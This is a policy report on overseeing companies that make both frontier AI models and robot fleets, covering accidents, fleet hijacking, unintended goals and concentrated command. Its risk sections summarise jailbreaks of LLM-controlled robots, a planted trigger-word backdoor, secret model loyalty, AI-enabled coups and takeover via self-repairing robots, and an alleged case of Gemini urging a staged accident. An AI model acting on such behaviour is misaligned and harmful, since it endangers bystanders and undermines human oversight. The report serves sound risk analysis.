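# Governing firms that build both frontier AI and robots

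## Which firms build both frontier AI and robots, and why this raises questions of oversight

An integrated firm is a company, or a group of companies under common control, that develops frontier AI models, controls large computing capacity and makes or operates robots. Common control means that one person or company can direct two legally separate firms. Almost no firm fits this definition completely. The closest match in late 2026 is two companies that Elon Musk leads: Tesla, which makes cars and a humanoid robot named Optimus, and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Google, some American start-ups and many Chinese manufacturers meet part of the definition.

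Governments already have rules for most of what these firms do. AI laws address the models, product laws address the robots, and labour laws address the places where people work beside them. An official overseeing a firm that builds both has to deal with all of these laws at once. The parts of the business also affect one another, since a change to a model in a data centre can alter what thousands of robots do the next morning. People disagree about whether regulators need new powers or only need to use their existing ones better.

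### Models, computers and machines

A frontier model, such as xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini, is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws usually define it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Such models take in text and images and produce text, code or instructions to other software. They have physical effects only when a person or a connected device acts on their output.

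A robot control model, also called a vision-language-action model (VLA), has the narrower job of turning camera images and an instruction into movements. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, credits Google DeepMind with the first VLA, RT-2. In the general design, a language model interprets sensor data and the system converts the result directly into action. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures and train it further on robot data, so it can recognise a mug before they train it to pick one up.

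A frontier model can also direct a robot from a data centre, dividing a request such as "clear the table" into steps and passing each step to a smaller control model on the machine. An overseer can then log the commands sent over the network or cut the connection. When a developer has built the general model into the control model, there is no such traffic to inspect.

Computing capacity matters both in the data centre where the firm trains its models and in the chip inside the robot that runs the finished model. Companies tend to report a data centre's size in megawatts of electrical power. A company's robot fleet is all the robots that receive software or commands from it, whoever owns them. If a warehouse buys forty humanoids and the manufacturer supplies their software, those robots are part of the manufacturer's fleet, even though the warehouse owns them.

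The definition of a robot also affects which firms count as integrated. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered thing that can sense itself or the world and physically act on it, and includes self-driving cars, drones and surgical instruments. Under this definition, Alphabet is a strong candidate because it owns both Google DeepMind and the robotaxi company Waymo. Amazon is also a strong candidate because it has its own models, data centres and warehouse robots. Neither firm would qualify under a definition that covered only humanoids.

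### How a recording becomes an update

Suppose a firm has robots that move parts from a bin to a tray. One turn of the loop between data, model and machine goes roughly like this:

1. A robot attempts the task, or a worker steers it by remote control, which engineers call teleoperation. The robot stores what it sensed, how it moved and what happened. One such record is an episode.
2. The robot sends its episodes to the firm's data centre, where staff and software sort them and mark failures such as a dropped part.
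3. The firm trains its control model on the new episodes together with older ones, and often with simulated ones.
4. Engineers fit the new model to the robot's onboard chip and try it on a few machines.
5. The firm sends the model to the whole fleet as an over-the-air update, meaning by network and without recalling the machines. The robots go back to work and record their new mistakes.

Because of the last step, the whole fleet shares each new model's improvements and faults. If the new model handles glass badly, every robot that received it will too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many machines fail together because they share software or parts.

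Tesla's cars show something close to the whole loop at scale. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving software and describes a release that distils the driving behaviour of the version for newer onboard computers into one that older cars can run. Optimus is at a much earlier stage. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has no fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do, and plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. The robot loop therefore runs inside the company, on machines Tesla owns and tasks it chooses. But the cars and robots share some computing infrastructure, as Tesla says its Cortex 2 data centre in Texas, with more than 115 megawatts of capacity, supports software development for both.

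Robot data is scarce, which is why a firm would build thousands of robots merely to practise. Stanford University compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) behind Meta's Llama 3 language model with about a million episodes in the largest robot collection. One episode holds many images and movements, so the ratio should not be taken literally. But developers cannot gather data on touch and grip from the internet as they can text. Simulation costs less, but it often misses the disorder of real settings and needs real recordings to calibrate it. Computing power seems to be less of an obstacle. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a note from multipliercg inviting research proposals, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation train on roughly 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields.

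If 10,000 robots each recorded fifty episodes a day (an assumed figure), they would match the size of the million-episode collection in two days, but not its variety. That collection covers about 150,000 tasks, and a model learns very little from the ten-thousandth recording of the same bin and tray. multipliercg lists as an open question whether robotics has a "flywheel" in which market share generates data and data generates progress. If it does, the firm with the largest fleet gains an advantage its rivals cannot easily buy, but owning the fleet matters much less if a few well-designed training centres can produce equally useful data.

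### The forms that integration takes

No single company below holds every layer in full. In late 2026 the position was approximately this:

| Firm | Frontier model | Training compute | Robot control model | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | No | Large | Yes | Yes, nearly all in-house |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Yes | Very large | No known product | No robot business |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Very large | Yes | Partners' machines |
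| Figure | No | Below frontier scale | Yes | Yes |
| Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech, Galbot, XPeng | No | Below frontier scale | Partial, varies by firm | Yes |

Tesla has integrated through internal growth. It designs the robot, the onboard chip and the control software, and trains that software in its own data centres. It has no general-purpose frontier model of its own, so it uses Grok, from its sister company. Tesla lists new functions for Grok in its cars that include making phone calls and adjusting the climate controls. These functions are trivial, but they already allow one firm's frontier model to act through another firm's machine.

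SpaceX has the layers that Tesla is short of. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its 2026 share offering, divides the business into space, connectivity and AI, with no robot segment. It describes Grok as a family of frontier models and puts the capacity of the COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II data centres at about 1.0 gigawatt, roughly five times the combined minimum that Tesla gives for its two Cortex sites. Willison (2026) quotes a passage of the prospectus in which SpaceX reports training Grok 5 at COLOSSUS II while selling capacity at both sites to Anthropic, a rival developer, for $1.25 billion a month. Because either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, an overseer who adds up a firm's data centres will learn what the firm could use within a few months, which may be much more than it uses now.

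The formal ties between Tesla and SpaceX are thin. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) reports that SpaceX and xAI bought about $650 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mostly batteries for xAI's data centres, and that Tesla owns less than 1% of SpaceX. The companies have announced two joint projects, a chip factory called Terafab and an AI agent platform called Macrohard, but as of May 2026 they had not settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property. The main link between the companies is Musk, who holds 84% of the votes in SpaceX and 20% in Tesla, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. His share of the votes gives him control of SpaceX. He is also Tesla's chief executive, but because he holds a minority of its votes, whether he controls Tesla depends on whether a given law defines control by votes or by who directs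 the company in practice. A merger would remove this doubt, and Sinkewicz (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*, reports that special committees at both companies are now considering one.

Google DeepMind works on robots mainly through partnerships. It has a frontier model, enormous computing capacity and a family of control models, Gemini Robotics, which MERICS ranks among the leaders. The humanoids belong to other companies, including Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Each partnership's contract determines who keeps the recordings and who may send updates. An official who looked only at share ownership would see two unrelated firms.

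Figure, an American start-up, is nearly the reverse. It builds humanoids and runs them on its own control model, Helix, but has no in-house general-purpose frontier model. A firm of this kind can run every step of the loop described above. This makes rules hard to draft, because a duty that applies only to developers of frontier models would miss Figure, and one that applies only to owners of robots would miss most of what Google DeepMind does.

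The Chinese firms are strong in hardware. MERICS reports that around 150 companies make humanoids, many of them using batteries, sensors and motors from the electric-car industry. Unitree's G1 costs about €11,650, against an estimated €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus, though the two robots are not equivalent. In software, MERICS finds progress in specific areas but no general foundation model. AgiBot's GO-1 is not a full vision-language-action model, and Galbot uses separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work. XPeng is the most similar to Tesla, since it is a carmaker that has reused its driving algorithms in a humanoid.

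Many Chinese firms rely on outside organisations for data and technology. Large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate training data for many start-ups, so part of the loop lies outside any one company. Most of the major firms also depend on the American chip designer Nvidia, which supplies onboard computers, simulation software and a control model called GR00T. Nvidia operates no comparable fleet, but a serious flaw in its tools could presumably reach the robots of several competitors at about the same time.

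### Robots built, sold and at work

Production figures for humanoids are easy to misread because some of the robots may never reach a customer or may do little work once they do. MERICS counts 12,800 humanoids made in China in 2025, about 90% of the world total, which implies about 14,200 worldwide. China made 556,000 industrial robots that year, mostly fixed, single-purpose machines. The humanoids went mainly to training centres, research laboratories, logistics and factories, and most industrial uses were small trials of one limited task.

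MERICS cites a calculation by Guotai Securities that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at CNY 160,000, or two years of a worker's cost at CNY 80,000 a year. Chinese humanoids cost CNY 300,000 to 500,000 on average. Guotai seems to assume that one robot replaces one worker, but the founder of UBTech, one of the leading makers, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. At that efficiency, the price would have to fall to about CNY 80,000, unless the robot works longer hours to make up the difference.

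Tesla has not published weekly output figures for its Optimus robot. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. Even at 300 a week, Tesla would build about 15,600 robots in a year, more than all of China's humanoid production in 2025, but that rate is under 2% of its eventual target of 20,000 a week. In October, Tesla described its Fremont line as an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

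Tesla's production capacity is even further from its actual output. Musk told investors in October that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line able to make a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). In early December he said large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). Outside customers are due to receive their first robots at about the same time, so sales to them in 2026 are effectively zero.

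Lambert reports that Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do fixed tasks in supervised areas, and the model now in production is not the one Tesla plans to sell. An overseer in December 2026 is therefore dealing with a fleet that may number in the thousands, is almost entirely on Tesla's premises, and does little that a conventional machine could not. The case for acting now depends on how fast this could change, and company targets are poor evidence of the pace.

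### Who oversees what

Responsibility for an integrated firm falls to authorities in at least six fields. In the United States and the European Union the main ones are these:

| Field | United States | European Union | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI law | No comprehensive federal statute; state laws such as California's SB 53 | AI Act: the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most high-risk systems | Models and their uses |
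| Product safety | Separate agencies for vehicles, medical devices and consumer goods | National market surveillance authorities, under machinery and other product law | The machine and its defects |
| Workplace safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration and state agencies | National labour inspectorates | Hazards to workers |
| Competition | Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department | European Commission, national authorities | Mergers and market power |
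| Trade | Commerce Department for chip exports; Federal Communications Commission for the Covered List of barred equipment; a US bar on foreign-made robots | National export licensing under common EU rules | What crosses the border |
| Privacy | State laws, Federal Trade Commission | National data protection authorities | Recordings of people |

Some of these rules have not yet taken effect. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. South Korea and Vietnam have general AI laws in force that sort systems by risk. China has no single AI statute but is developing standards for embodied AI, meaning AI that can sense and act through a machine.

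The alleged gap is in what the rules and authorities in the table leave uncovered. A robot control model may use too little training compute to count as a frontier model, in which case the strictest AI rules do not apply to it. Product authorities examine the machine, but an over-the-air update can change its behaviour afterwards. A company that keeps its robots for its own use does not sell them, which in the United States leaves oversight of Optimus mostly to workplace inspectors, who are trained in machine guards, injuries and safe distances. No authority in the table has the standing task of examining one company's data centres together with its sister company's robots. multipliercg also raises the technical question of how monitoring, sandboxing (confining a system to a closed test environment) and shutdown would work once an AI system has a body.

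The gap is narrower in Europe than described above. Freshfields points out that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can apply to a model that is part of a robot, and that its high-risk rules apply to AI in machinery and vehicles that other EU law already covers.

The opposing view is that existing product law is enough. A robot that crushes someone's hand is dangerous whether or not its maker also builds frontier AI, and safety regulators, labour inspectors and courts have long dealt with dangerous machines. They can order a recall or stop a production line without knowing how a neural network works. A special regime for integrated firms would, for now, apply to a handful of companies whose robots are still mostly being tested indoors, and it might discourage the firms best able to test a model and a machine together. The United Kingdom comes closest to this position in practice.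 It has no general AI statute and leaves each regulator to apply existing law. Freshfields considers this approach harder to map than the EU's, but not necessarily lighter.

This view looks right for a single injury at a single site, and little in the present record of humanoids contradicts it. It is less convincing for a change that reaches a whole fleet overnight. Britain itself made an exception for self-driving vehicles in 2024, when it passed the Automated Vehicles Act to give them their own rules on safety and liability. The American vehicle regulator is proposing to amend safety standards that were written for vehicles with human drivers. A self-driving car does only one job, but many already operate among the public, and the authorities in both countries found that the older law needed changing.

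## Judging what a robot fleet adds to the risk of a frontier model

An integrated firm may need more oversight than existing law provides, depending on how much risk its robots add. An assessor can estimate this by comparing the firm first with a developer that has the same frontier model but no robots, and then with two unconnected companies, one owning the model and the other the robots. The second comparison matters because many alarming findings about robots have nothing to do with integration. For example, a vacuum cleaner that a stranger can steer is equally dangerous in the home whether or not its maker has ever trained an AI model.

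The assessor also has to sort harms by cause. Suppose a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm. Its control model may have misjudged a distance, an intruder may have taken over the robot, the model may have been pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or someone at the firm may have ordered the blow. These causes correspond to four risks: accidents, hijacking, unintended goals, and the concentration of power in whoever commands the fleet. Better testing might have caught the misjudged distance, but it would not stop someone at the firm from ordering an attack.

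*Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) instead groups twelve risks by the kind of harm, under four headings. The physical risks are deliberate and accidental injury, and the informational risks are privacy violations and misinformation. The economic risks are lost jobs, inequality and concentrated power. The social risks are bias, unclear liability, lack of trust, unhealthy attachment to robots and wider changes to society. The list helps an assessor avoid overlooking harms, particularly those that arise when robots work well, such as lost jobs. But it includes both misaligned behaviour and faulty hardware under accidental injury, and an assessor should keep the two separate because the evidence for them is so different.

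### Accidents to bystanders

Unlike a chatbot, a robot can injure people directly, including people who never chose to use it. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will fall. They also cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, though faster work, rather than worse judgement by the robots, may explain some of the rise.

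The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), a white paper from a new non-profit, puts published success rates for general-purpose robot control models at around 80% to 90% in controlled tests. At 90%, a robot that attempted 300 tasks a day would fail 30 times. In most of those failures, the robot would drop a part or freeze. The institute expects developers to fix these problems without prompting, since nobody will keep a robot at home that fails so often. It worries more about a model that does well in every test and then causes harm in a setting unlike the tests.

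Common-cause failures can occur without an integrated firm, since competing manufacturers may share a supplier such as Nvidia. Integration mainly affects who can notice the fault. A manufacturer that buys its control model from another company has a reason to test each version and can refuse it. When one firm trains the model and also owns the robots, no outside buyer checks the model. But that firm has the recordings, the model and the machines, so it may find and correct a fault in days, while two separate suppliers might still be disputing who was responsible. Integration could therefore raise or lower the risk of accidents, and the firm's own testing record is the best guide to which.

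### Hijacking of many robots at once

The fullest public analysis of hijacking comes from the research organisation RAND. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, consider what could happen if attackers used artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, to take over robots already at work in the United States. They count cars and drones as robots as well as household and business machines. A hijacked robot, in their account, is like a disloyal employee, since it is already inside the building and people are used to it. Their table of threats runs roughly as follows:

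| Who takes control | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
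| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

In the scenario for the catastrophic column, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They carry explosives to oil and gas tanks while other vehicles block the roads emergency services would use. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container capacity.

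The table shows what could happen but not how likely any of it is, so an assessor cannot use it to decide which cell to worry about first. It also has no row for the company that runs the fleet, which is a serious omission for an integrated firm. The omission is odd because the paper's best-known claim is that robots might be "one software update or hack away" from hostile control, and updates normally come from the manufacturer. Vermeer and colleagues apply this claim most directly to robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI. Tesla was still struggling with Optimus's hands in late 2026, so its humanoids do not yet fit that description.

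The paper's remedy is a three-layer pyramid. At the base is safety, which means engineers design the robot to work safely near people, lose abilities gradually when something breaks, and move out of the way when it can no longer do its job. People also monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation. The middle layer is security against both physical tampering and network attacks. At the top is law, including liability, standards, rules on use and, for the most dangerous cases, bans. In a warehouse, for example, a built-in speed limit restricts what an intruder could do with a robot, encryption makes the intrusion harder, and liability gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for both.

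The pyramid is suited to addressing accidents and hijacking. It does much less to address misuse by the fleet's legitimate commander, because good security ensures that the robots obey only that person.

Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts. They find few, if any, "no regrets" options that would limit risky combinations of capabilities without hurting competitiveness. The same abilities make a robot both useful and dangerous. A humanoid can do far more work than a robot vacuum, but it can also do far more harm if hacked. The researchers add that existing practice for securing physical machines could reduce the risks if companies applied it properly.

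Many companies do not secure their robot fleets well, judging by what security researchers have published. How far an intruder could get has depended largely on whether the weakness was in the robot or in the maker's servers. The best-documented weaknesses in robots themselves are in Unitree's. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), researchers disclosed a flaw that gave anyone within Bluetooth range complete control of two robot dog models and two humanoid models, and one infected robot could pass the attack to others nearby. The magazine believed this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. Unitree had stopped answering the researchers two months earlier, and after publication it said it had finished most of the fixes.

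A different researcher fully compromised Unitree's G1 humanoid in 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an intruder could have switched off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). The researcher tested the attack's spread between robots on only two machines in one room, so it is unknown how far it would spread in a warehouse. Unitree responded better this time, fixing the fault in its cloud service within about two months and paying a reward. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports that a security expert took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, and that it rushed at the outlet's reporter swinging its fist.

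Weaknesses in a maker's servers can expose more robots because an intruder does not have to be nearby. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) describes a flaw that allowed remote control of about 7,000 robot vacuums and live access to their cameras and microphones. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that the machines were in 24 countries, and that DJI fixed the flaw and promised $30,000 to the engineer who found it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that researchers using an AI tool found 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robot products and confirmed that they could send commands to any machine in a connected fleet of 267. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, the pseudonymous researcher BobDaHacker found that anyone could control Pudu's service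 robots in restaurants and hospitals. Pudu ignored the warnings for weeks, then replied within 48 hours once its customers had heard about the problem.

In December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of 1,134 weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises it. An attacker could exploit 79% of the weaknesses over a network or from nearby. Only half of the 255 that concerned robots specifically had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The group estimated that 81 of the 255 could have serious physical effects, but this figure is not a count of attacks.

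Researchers found these weaknesses, and none of the reports describes an injured bystander. The sample is also skewed toward Unitree, partly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy. Hardly anyone outside Tesla can examine an Optimus, so the lack of published flaws is not evidence that it is secure.

None of these companies develops a frontier model, so large-scale hijacking does not depend on integration. A frontier developer may well have a stronger security team than a maker of vacuum cleaners, but integration makes a successful break-in more useful to an intruder. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of robots that run on general-purpose AI models, lists compromised updates and cloud services among the routes of attack, and notes that one compromised machine can spread failures across a fleet. An intruder who reached those systems at an integrated firm might also gain access to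 the frontier model, and could use it to direct thousands of robots, far too many for a human team to steer individually.

Language models give robots another weakness, because a person with ordinary access may be able to get past the model's safeguards without breaking into anything. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes 2024 tests on a Unitree robot dog, a wheeled robot that used ChatGPT, and a self-driving simulator from Nvidia. The researchers defeated the safeguards of all three systems with a 100% success rate. One of the three existed only in simulation, and developers have since replaced the models, but safeguards trained on text may still transfer badly to machines. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude steered a robot and photographed confidential material for a user, although it refuses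 to disclose a user's secrets in text. A firm that builds both models and robots has an advantage here because it can train and test the safeguards on its own robots, while a manufacturer that rents a chatbot has to rely on the safeguards carrying over.

### A model that pursues unintended goals

Some AI researchers fear that training could leave a model with goals that its developers did not intend. A model confined to software would usually need people to take physical steps toward those goals. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. He got tired of waiting for the truck and went home. With a capable robot, the plan would not have depended on him. The institute adds that the alleged behaviour followed a long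 conversation, and that it knows of no evidence of current models pursuing such goals without one.

Coefficient Giving, the funder behind the multipliercg note on robotics, makes a similar point about a lasting takeover by AI. A system that turned against the people who maintain its hardware would undermine its own survival, so it would first need machines that could repair and supply themselves. On this view, progress in robotics would help make such a takeover possible, and nobody has yet worked out how much progress it would take.

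For now, a robot fleet adds little to the risk of a frontier model. The Physical AI Safety Institute concedes that it would be easier for a frontier model to get a person to do something than to do it with a robot. This could change within a few years if control models improve as quickly as language models have, as robotics investors are betting they will.

Integration may matter sooner through software development than through direct control of the robots. Suppose the firm's frontier model writes code for the robots, produces the simulations in which engineers test them and helps decide whether a new version is ready. A model with unintended goals could then affect the fleet through an ordinary update. Two separate companies might use AI in the same way, but the robot maker would at least have reason to check what it received from the other. An assessor can ask an integrated firm which steps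 between writing the code and sending the update involve a person who does not rely on the same model. No public case shows harm of this kind in a robot fleet, so it would be wrong to treat it as likely, but the question is still more useful today than asking whether the firm's humanoids might rebel.

### Power over the fleet

A person who already commands a fleet does not need to hijack it. In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that seizing power has always required cooperation. A leader who wants to rule by force needs soldiers to hold buildings and officials to keep services running, and these people can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check, especially if developers had made the systems loyal to one person, openly or in secret, or if only a few people could use the most capable systems.

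Software might replace many officials, but it cannot guard a door or drive a crowd from a square, as robots could. Perlo and colleagues also describe an economic route to power, in which robot owners depend less on workers while customers depend more on the owners. They think this could concentrate corporate power quickly and might even help someone carry out a coup. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation with many capable robots could be extremely hard to dismantle if it misused them.

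There is some technical evidence that a model could be given a secret loyalty. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that computer scientists planted a hidden backdoor in an AI model and could trigger dangerous behaviour with one secret code word. This was a deliberate test, so it isn't evidence about any company's products, but anyone who can alter a fleet's model before release could in principle do the same. Manufacturers have also shipped products with hidden access, intentionally or not. *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (Axios, 2025) reports that Unitree's Go1 robot dogs came with an apparent backdoor that let anyone spy on customers.

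On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, Elon Musk himself raised the question of who would command the company's robots. He worried that he might build an enormous "robot army" and then lose his position. Electrek (2025) quotes him asking, "do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army?" He said he wanted influence, not control. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025), he also said he should not have so many votes "that I can't be fired if I go insane". At the time, he was asking shareholders to approve a pay package. The news site Futurism reports that he wanted to raise his stake from 13% to 25%, and that the package's targets included a million Optimus robots.

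The head of the closest thing to an integrated firm gave command of the fleet as his reason for wanting more votes, and the package would have increased his votes partly as a reward for building that fleet. It would be unfair to read a plan for a coup into his remarks, since "army" may have meant only a very large number of machines, and Tesla presents Optimus as a worker. Command also depends on the staff who control the update system. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal means little if those staff keep taking that person's orders. An assessor therefore needs to know who can remove the chief executive and whether anyone can send a command to the whole fleet without a second person's approval.

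Integration matters more for this risk than for the others because it removes an obstacle. When separate companies own the model and the robots, the AI developer can withdraw its model and the manufacturer can refuse an update. A company that controls both faces neither constraint. Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that control over robots tends to build up among the companies that supply the models and platforms, while the effects appear where the robots work. A regulator who visits only those places may never meet the people who control the robots.

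Existing policy does little about concentration of power. Perlo and colleagues reviewed American, British and EU rules for conventional robots, automated vehicles and virtual AI agents, and found a significant lack of governance on this risk in all three. They found the same for job losses, inequality, attachment to robots and wider changes to society. The review may overstate the gap somewhat, because its discussion of economic rules covers employment law and a dockworkers' union but not merger control or company law, the usual means of limiting private power. However, those laws were written with prices and shareholders in mind, and it is doubtful how much they could do about control of physical machines.

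There are three serious objections. The simplest is that humanoid fleets are tiny and, in Tesla's case, still mostly in the company's own buildings. Liu notes that robots running on general-purpose AI are still largely in research, pilots or early sales, and that certification, installation and maintenance will slow their spread. This objection holds for humanoids but is weaker for cars, because Tesla's driving software is already in wide use. Cars can't occupy a government building, but in RAND's port scenario vehicles only have to block roads and carry loads.

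The robots are also weak. They run out of power, fall over and break, and the people who charge and repair them could refuse to do so, much as soldiers can refuse orders. Coefficient Giving lists as an open question what a "robot army" would technically require, and includes self-repair and long periods without human help among the possible requirements. The need for maintenance is a real obstacle to anyone who wants to hold power for months, but it gives little protection against an act that takes only an afternoon.

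A third objection is that most of the catastrophes people fear from AI do not require robots. A model running in a data centre could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Assessors therefore have good reason to spend most of their effort on the frontier model itself. But robots could still add to the risk, even in forms far short of an army. Coefficient Giving points out that robots able to attack particular leaders or run a biological laboratory unaided might be enough for a catastrophe.

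On balance, the objections hold for the humanoid fleets of 2026, and the evidence does not justify limiting their size because of a possible coup. But firms are deciding who holds the votes and who may send updates now, while the fleets are small, and those decisions will be much harder to change when there are a million robots. The evidence is also incomplete, because RAND leaves out robots that states build for war, and Perlo and colleagues deal mainly with civilian uses. Neither examines the machines that would be most useful in a coup.

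### A worked comparison of two fleets

An integrated firm has two hypothetical fleets, one with 500 robots in five warehouses and the other with 500,000 robots in 500,000 homes. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, and none is based on a real injury rate.

- Each warehouse robot works 16 hours a day among trained staff who can reach a stop button. Each household robot works four hours a day, with nobody trained nearby.
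- In normal use, either kind causes one injury needing medical care per million hours.
- A faulty update reaches the whole fleet and multiplies that rate by 100 for one day, until the firm withdraws it.
- A hijacker gains control of 10% of the fleet before the firm cuts the connection, and one in every 100 hijacked robots injures someone.
- A warehouse robot needs a technician twelve times a year and a household robot once. One technician can make 1,000 visits a year.

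| Risk | 500 warehouse robots | 500,000 household robots | What integration changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in a normal year | About 3 injuries | About 730 injuries | Little |
| One day on a faulty update | About 1 injury | About 200 injuries | No outside buyer tests the update, but the firm can correct it sooner |
| One hijacking | 50 robots, with an even chance of one injury | 50,000 robots, about 500 injuries | One break-in may reach both the model and the fleet |
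| Unintended goals | Very low | Low now, higher if the robots become much more capable | The frontier model may help to write the robots' software |
| Power of the commander | Negligible outside the five sites; 6 technicians could refuse to help | Mostly from home recordings and customers' dependence; 500 technicians could refuse | One person may direct the model, the updates and the robots |

The household fleet has a thousand times as many robots but only 250 times as many accidents in a normal year, because each robot works a quarter of the hours. Assuming equal injury rates probably understates the household figure, because homes have children, stairs and no safety officer. The last two rows contain no injury estimates because any figure would be a guess.

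Fleet size explains nearly all of the difference in accident and hijacking risk, so an independent manufacturer with 500,000 household robots would deserve almost the same scrutiny for those risks. The integrated firm warrants additional scrutiny mainly over unintended goals and command of the robots. Its 500 warehouse robots hardly warrant that additional scrutiny yet, unless the firm uses them to prepare the software for its household robots.

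The totals also depend heavily on how the firm releases updates. If it had first sent the faulty version to 1% of the homes and caught the problem there, that version would have caused about two injuries instead of 200.

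## Setting the threshold at which rules apply

A threshold is the level of something, such as training compute, revenue or fleet size, at which a legal duty begins. The main AI laws measure training compute, and a robot's model usually needs far less of it than a frontier model. A manufacturer with 500,000 household robots could therefore have none of the duties of a frontier developer. The size of its fleet is a good reason to give it some duties, chiefly over updates and who can command the robots. But it does not justify lowering the compute threshold, because one low enough to cover robots would also cover many small laboratories.

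### Present and proposed thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings it under the act's rules for models with systemic risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that exceeding this threshold is sufficient but not necessary for those rules to apply. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can amend the threshold, but it was still 10^25 FLOP in May, when Sexton (2026) compared the main laws in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*.

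California's threshold is ten times higher. The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model has broad training data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report when releasing it. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have further duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

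An earlier draft set the revenue figure at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two figures. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

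Congress is considering three serious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as similar in structure, each creating a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None would override stronger state laws.

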